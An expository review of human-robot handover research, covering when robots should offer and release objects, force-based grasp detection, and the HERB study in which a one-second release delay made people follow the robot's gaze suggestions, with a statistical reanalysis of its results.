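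The crafting assistant built by Tian and colleagues both gave and received objects. It learned from a human operator's choices when to approach, extend its arm and finish. Its three timing decisions were right 98% to 99% of the time on recorded sessions, but in live sessions an observer rated 37% of its handovers as bad. The robot often mistook gluing or painting gestures for a cue and moved too early, and the observer noted timing errors with 15 of the 20 participants during painting. Six participants said they felt rushed or found the robot impatient.

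The recorded data probably made the task look easier than it was. Tian and colleagues had discarded many of the moments when the robot should do nothing, so that they were no more common than the moments when it should act. The robot also saw only the participant's posture, while the operator knew when someone had finished a step and needed the next piece.

Robots that learn whole movements from demonstrations can start too early for another reason. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robots to pass tools and parts during assembly. From each camera view, their models predicted the next 1.6 seconds of movement. In the demonstrations, the robot waited until the person held out a hand, but a prediction made just before the hand appeared had to include the start of the robot's reach. The models therefore learned to sometimes predict a handover when the robot should wait,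 and the robots sometimes offered a tool before the person was ready.

Making the robot predict more often reduces these false starts but can make its movement less smooth. Xu and colleagues instead steered the model away from false starts while it was running, without retraining it. In a study with 16 people, this made the work faster and led to fewer failures than predicting more often.

People may still want a robot to act without being asked if it chooses the right moment. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a coloured tower from memory while a small robot fetched bricks that were out of reach. Twelve preferred the robot to fetch them unasked, five preferred to ask, and one preferred to work alone, even though everyone was faster on average without the robot. An operator sitting nearby secretly controlled the robot and sent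 it for a brick once the participant had placed the first brick of a new layer. Progress on the tower is much easier to interpret than the gestures that the crafting assistant misread.

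## Deciding when to let go

Once the receiver has hold of the object, the robot has to decide when to open its hand. If it lets go too soon, the object may fall, and if it holds on too long, the receiver has to tug. When one person hands an object to another, about half a second passes between the receiver's first touch and the giver's final release. Most work on robot givers aims for a similarly quick release. In 2014, Srinivasa and three colleagues instead had HERB hold on for an extra second, so that people would look up from its hand and notice what its head was doing.

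### Sensing that the receiver has a grip

Like HERB, many robots that hand over objects let go when they sense a pull, usually once the force on a sensor in the wrist or hand passes a set threshold. This works for people who know they have to pull. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at 3 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up 300 grams. They watched 68 people who had never physically interacted with the robot take objects from it. At least 27 of them held on without pulling hard enough in one or more handovers. Some told the robot to let go, but it could not respond to speech, so its hand opened only ten seconds after it had asked them to take the object.

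A robot can shorten this wait by recognising a grasp instead of waiting for a pull. Han and Yanco compared three kinds of release with 36 people in *The Effects of Proactive Release Behaviors During Human-Robot Handovers* (2019). A robot with a force threshold took a median of 1.3 seconds to release the object if its arm had to be fully extended first, and 1.2 seconds if it could let go earlier. When the robot looked for the falling pattern of force that a grasp produces, the release took 0.5 seconds. Of the 29 people who named a single favourite, 20 chose this version. Participants also found it more fluent and easier to take things from.

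A receiver's grasp is harder to detect while the robot's arm is still moving, because the movement also puts force on the sensor. Penzotti and Controzzi (2025), in *Enhancing Object Release Fluency in Robot to Human Handover*, had a robot estimate the object's weight and balance beforehand, predict the forces its own movement would cause, and subtract them from the sensor reading. With 15 receivers, the robot typically detected a touch in under a tenth of a second, though its fingers then took about as long to start opening.

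Penzotti and Controzzi also varied how fast the hand opened. People felt a slow release came too late. Matching the release to the speed of the receiver's reach, as human givers do, did no better overall than always opening the hand fast, though the team had expected it to. Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2025), in *Impact of Object Weight in Handovers*, instead adapted the release to the object's weight.

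Receivers who see a robot's mistake coming can compensate for it. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026) therefore tested release decisions with 12 blindfolded people and 30 objects. The blindfold isolates the robot's decision, but it rules out studying any visual cues the robot gives as it lets go.

### Holding on so that people look up

A robot may have to tell the receiver something during a handover, such as where to put the object. Speech works poorly in a noisy room or when the receiver is already talking to someone, so the robot could look at the right place instead. Henny Admoni and Brian Scassellati, then at Yale University, tried this on HERB with Dragan and Srinivasa, but people stared at the robot's hand and ignored its head.

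In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication*, Admoni, Dragan and colleagues (2014) tested a robot that deliberately delays releasing an object until its head has turned. They wanted the robot's look to come during the transfer itself. The receiver might take an earlier look as part of arranging the handover, and might already have turned away by the time of a later one.

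HERB handed each participant five blocks, one at a time, to sort into a yellow box or a blue box:

- **Blocks 1 and 2** were solid, one of each colour.
- **Block 3** was half yellow and half blue, with the first block's colour on top. HERB looked at the box for the colour underneath.
- **Block 4** was solid, in the same colour as the first.
- **Block 5** was 70% one colour and 30% the other, with the main colour on top. HERB looked at the box for the minority colour.

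A force sensor in the hand detected when the participant grasped a block. HERB then took one second to turn its head to a box, looked at it for two seconds and took another second to turn back. For half the participants, the hand always opened as the head began to turn. For the other half, it opened one second later on blocks 3 and 5, once the head had finished turning to the box.

The suggestion for the fifth block went against the two most obvious ways of sorting, by main colour and by the colour on top. Only one of the 14 people who did not notice HERB's suggestions put that block in the suggested box, so without a prompt, few people would have chosen that box. The third block was a milder test because it had no main colour.

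The team also varied what HERB did before each suggestion. In one version, it looked from the participant's face to the block and back. In the other, its head moved just as far, but sideways and pointing down, so it never made eye contact. Eight people took part in each combination of delay and gaze style, 32 in all. They all knew beforehand that HERB would move its head and might offer suggestions, and that they could choose the box themselves.

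### What the extra second changed

With the delay, 63% of participants followed the suggestion for the fifth block, compared with 19% without the delay. The table gives the counts for this result and three related ones. Admoni and colleagues used regressions whose p-values rely on approximations that can be poor in small samples. The last column uses Fisher's exact test, which avoids these approximations by counting all the ways the same totals could be split between the two groups.

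| Result | With delay | Without delay | Published p | Fisher's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion for block 5 | 10 of 16 | 3 of 16 | .009 | .03 |
| Noticed that HERB was making suggestions | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 | .03 | .07 |
| Said they had followed the suggestion for block 5 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 16 | .0002 | .002 |
| Followed it, among those who noticed suggestions | 10 of 12 | 2 of 6 | .035 | .11 |

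The main result holds under the stricter test, but by a smaller margin. Participants' own reports are weaker evidence that they noticed more, but the videos support it. In a session of about 2 minutes 20 seconds, participants looked at HERB's head for an average of 50.6 seconds with the delay and 24.7 seconds without it (p = .001). The two delays together added only two seconds, so most of the extra looking must have happened at other times.

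No one experienced a delay on the fourth block, but people who had experienced one on the third were still more likely to be looking at HERB's head when it turned to a box (p = .008). One unexpected pause may therefore be enough to change where someone looks next time. On the fifth block, the same difference was not significant at the team's threshold of .01, which allowed for testing five blocks separately (p = .025).

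The published figures for the third block contain an error. They show 75% of people following the suggestion with the delay and 56% without it, which would make 66% overall, but the paper reports 59% overall. A rate of 44% without the delay would fit both that total and the published test statistic, so 56% is probably the share who did *not* follow the suggestion. The corrected gap is larger, with 12 people following the suggestion when there was a delay and 7 when there wasn't, but it still falls just short of significance (p = .057).

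Eye contact made no significant difference. Seven of the 16 people who received eye contact followed the suggestion for the fifth block, compared with six of the 16 who received none. With groups this small, only a large effect would have been detected, and HERB's "face" was a flat platform with two camera lenses for eyes.

The delay did not work on everyone. A few people responded by concentrating harder on the hand and pulling the block. HERB's movements were scripted, so the robot could not detect whether someone was looking up or tugging.

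### Whether the delay does more than attract attention

Part of the rise in compliance can be explained by more people noticing HERB's suggestions, since people who see a suggestion are more likely to follow it. Across both groups, 12 of the 18 people who noticed the suggestions followed the one for the fifth block, compared with 1 of the 14 who didn't notice them. If those two rates had applied equally with and without the delay, the difference in noticing alone would have produced compliance of about 52% with the delay and 29% without it. This difference is roughly half of the observed gap between 63% and 19%.

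Admoni and colleagues argue that the delay also has its own effect, because it raised compliance even among people who had noticed the suggestions. The evidence for this is the 18 people in the last row of the table, only six of whom had no delay. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of .11, so the difference could well be due to chance.

Random assignment made the two groups of 16 comparable, but not the 12 and the 6 who noticed the suggestions, and a better test would not fix that. The six noticed without help, while some of the 12 probably noticed only because of the delay, and these may be different kinds of people. Noticing is also a coarse measure. Participants reported it after the task, so someone who saw HERB look at a box on the fourth block but missed it on the fifth would still count as having noticed.

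The team offers two explanations for why the delay had an effect beyond drawing attention. The first is that it made the head movement so conspicuous that people went along with it, without reading any meaning into the pause. Admoni and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since people who had already recognised the suggestions should not have needed a more conspicuous head movement. The second is that people thought the pause was deliberate and were more willing to follow a robot that seemed to act on purpose. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers propose measuring how much agency people attribute to HERB before and after the delayed handovers.

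A simpler possibility is that the delay changed the order of events. Without it, participants had the block before HERB's head had reached the box, and some may have started sorting before the suggestion was clear. The delay kept them from starting until HERB was looking at the box. A test could put the suggestion first without any delay by having HERB turn its head before the person grasped the block and then let go at once. High compliance in that version would suggest that order matters more than the pause.

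### Gaze without a delay

A robot's gaze can affect a handover without any delay if the gaze comes earlier. For *Meet Me where I'm Gazing* (2014), Moon, Zheng and colleagues first filmed 120 handovers of water bottles between people. In 68% of them, the giver looked at the place where the two hands would meet and never at the receiver's face. In another 13%, the giver looked there and then up at the receiver as the receiver touched the bottle.

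The team copied both patterns on a PR2, a two-armed robot with a movable head, and added a version in which the head stayed pointed at the ground. They analysed the first bottle handover to each of 96 people. The robot's arm needed 2.02 seconds to reach its final position.

| Where the robot looked | Average time at which people reached |
|---|---|
| At the handover location | 1.91 seconds |
| At the location, then at the person's face | 2.26 seconds |
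| At the ground | 2.54 seconds |

The only significant difference, 0.63 seconds, was between looking at the handover location and looking at the ground. It was enough for people to start reaching before the arm had stopped. The comparison cannot show whether looking at the handover location speeds people up or looking at the ground slows them down, since a robot that stares at the ground may seem unready. People may have preferred the version with eye contact, which they chose in 21 of 32 direct comparisons with the version that only looked at the location. Zheng, Moon and colleagues (2014), in *Human behavioural responses to robot head gaze during robot-to-human handovers*, went through videos of 97 people frame by frame and found that the robot's gaze also changed where receivers looked.

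These results are compatible with HERB's. The PR2 looked at a place that already mattered to the receiver, who was still waiting for the bottle, whereas HERB looked at a box unrelated to the handover just as the person was busy taking hold of a block. Gaze may need to be combined with a delay only when it competes with the hand for attention.

Reaching early helps a person only if the robot is ready to let go. Moon and colleagues warn that a person who grabs the object before the robot is ready may pull hard and damage or drop it. A robot that uses its gaze to speed people up would therefore benefit from a release method that also works while the arm is moving, such as Penzotti and Controzzi's.

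The order of looks may matter as well. A 2025 study described in Flinders University's *Eyes on the prize* found that people were most likely to read gaze as a request for help when someone looked at an object, made eye contact and then looked at the same object again. They responded the same way to a human and a robot. HERB looked at the box only once, between two looks at the person's face, which may be why its eye contact was unsuccessful.

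Robots can now move their heads and eyes far more naturally than HERB could. In *Eye, Robot*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recordings of human gaze. Its average squared error in reproducing those movements was about 80 times smaller than that of a controller with fixed rules for coordinating eyes and head. They did not ask observers whether the model's movements looked natural or test it in a handover.

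### When a pause is worth it

Admoni and colleagues conclude that smoothness should come second when a robot has something to communicate during a handover. If fluency means short waits, their delay deliberately makes a handover less fluent, and one second is long for a transfer that takes people half a second. Han and Yanco's participants noticed a difference of less than a second and described the slower releases as difficult. The HERB participants rated the robot's friendliness, its intelligence and how well they worked with it as a team, but the paper does not report those ratings, so it is unclear how the delay affected their experience.

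Even without a delay, the handover that is best for the team is not always the one people like best. *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers* compared three robots, only one of which adjusted its timing to how busy the receiver was. When receivers had more to do, the researchers found a trade-off between team performance and people's experience of the work. A designer might accept a pause before a single handover that carries a warning, but not every time a robot hands over one of a hundred screws.

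The benefit of HERB's delay is also uncertain, because people who follow a suggestion do not necessarily do the task better. The blocks had no correct box, and the researchers chose suggestions that made little sense, such as putting a mostly blue block in the yellow box. The result shows that a pause can help a robot persuade people to follow such suggestions, but a robot that had misidentified an object could be just as persuasive.

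Other experiments have measured performance, though without handovers. For *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot* (2021), Morillo-Mendez, Schrooten and Mozos showed 276 people a video of a robot naming sandwich ingredients for them to click on. When the robot also turned its head towards the right ingredient, people chose it in 2.18 seconds instead of 2.59. They found no such benefit among the 116 people who said they had noticed no difference in the robot's behaviour, which fits the HERB team's view that a robot has to get people's attention first. In Admoni, Weng and colleagues' *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations* (2016), a robot's nonverbal cues helped people remember and complete a hard task but made little difference to an easy one. Sorting five blocks is easy, so it may be a poor test of how useful a robot's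 gaze can be.

People also adjust to how reliable the cues are. The *Research Digest* of Pupil Labs, which makes eye trackers, describes two studies in which trust in a robot fell sharply when its cues became unreliable and recovered gradually once they were correct again. HERB gave its participants only two odd suggestions in just over two minutes, so they had little chance to learn whether its advice was worth following. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment, either with odd suggestions or with useful ones.
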